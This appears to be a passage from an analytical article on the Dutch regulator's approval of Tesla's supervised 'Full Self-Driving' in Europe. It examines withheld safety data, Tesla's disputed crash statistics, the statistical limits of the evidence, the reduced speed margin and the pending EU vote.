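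Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety who helped draft European rules on automated driving, told Reuters he saw no reason to keep the details of the tests secret. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that Tesla repeatedly pressed RDW for confidentiality, though RDW says it decides for itself what to withhold. Reuters also reported that RDW called the system "safer than" other driver assistance systems in April and "at least as safe as" them in June. The second claim is weaker, and without the data outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence changed or only the wording.

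Secrecy also meant that the public argument was largely about Tesla's American marketing statistics rather than the better evidence RDW held. Tesla had sent them to Dutch and Swedish regulators, including a claim that cars using the system travel seven times as far between crashes as the average driver. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) found that the statistics compared Tesla crashes severe enough to trigger airbags with a national rate that included much milder ones, and new Teslas with much older cars. RDW replied that it does not rely on "marketing claims or external statistics". Norway's road authority, which had seen some of RDW's data, told drivers that Tesla's published figures made the system look safer than those data did.

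### What Tesla's evidence can support

Mannes reported for Reuters that on 1 September Tesla published the file it had given European regulators in April, along with new European collision counts.

| Evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in North America, nearly 2 billion miles in 2025 | 40–69% fewer major collisions than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road | Drivers choose when to use the system |
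| Tesla's test fleet in eight European countries, 793,000 miles | No collisions that Tesla attributes to the system | Too few miles |
| Fixed routes in six European cities, 230,000 scenario tests | No safety-critical events, and a 99.7% pass rate at pedestrian crossings | Repeated tests on the same routes are not independent |
| Customers in five European countries, April to August 2026 | 12 collisions, a rate 4.1 times lower than for manually driven Teslas | Drivers choose when to use the system |

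By the 3/n rule, the test fleet's collision-free record is compatible with a rate of up to 3.8 collisions per million miles. That is twice the American rate of police-reported crashes, so the record could not show that the system was as safe as an average driver.

The customer data are more informative. Tesla's figures imply that the 12 collisions happened over roughly 100 million kilometres with the system on. Allowing only for chance, the 95% confidence interval for the factor of 4.1 is about 2.3 to 7.9, so the difference is too large to be luck. The system might still explain little of the difference. Tesla says its comparisons of customer driving separate road types but do not account for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation.

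An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose cars have 0.2 collisions per million kilometres in easy conditions and 2 in hard ones, whether or not the system is on. If drivers do 95% of their driving with the system in easy conditions, but only 60% of their manual driving, the rates are

with the system: 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.29

without it: 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.40 × 2 = 0.92

The system would appear to cut collisions by more than two-thirds while making no difference at all.

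The figures also describe the system and its driver together. Tesla argues, correctly for this approval, that a supervised system should be judged this way. But the figures place almost no limit on how often the network itself makes a dangerous error. Suppose that all 12 collisions began with such an error. If drivers correct 90% of dangerous errors, the network made 120, or one every 830,000 kilometres. If they correct 99.9%, it made 12,000, or one every 8,300 kilometres. The collision rate would be the same in both cases until drivers began to pay less attention. ETSC's questions about phones and over-reliance therefore matter as much as the crash statistics, and these data provide no support for running the system without a driver.

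### Speeding and the European vote

Tesla's critics managed to change one part of the approval, the speed margin, which they could check for themselves. The system could exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which means driving at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, with a braking distance more than twice as long. France and Sweden objected, and Germany raised similar concerns while favouring a quick approval. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved a lower margin in November at Tesla's request. A speed margin is an ordinary requirement that engineers can write down, trace and test. Critics could not get the claim about overall risk corrected in the same way, because they did not know which figures RDW had relied on.

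The Dutch approval covers only the Netherlands unless other countries recognise it or the EU extends it to all member states. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, reports that 12 of the 27 member states had accepted the system by late November. EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 member states, representing 65% of the population. The committee responsible had postponed its vote from 1 December to 15 December.
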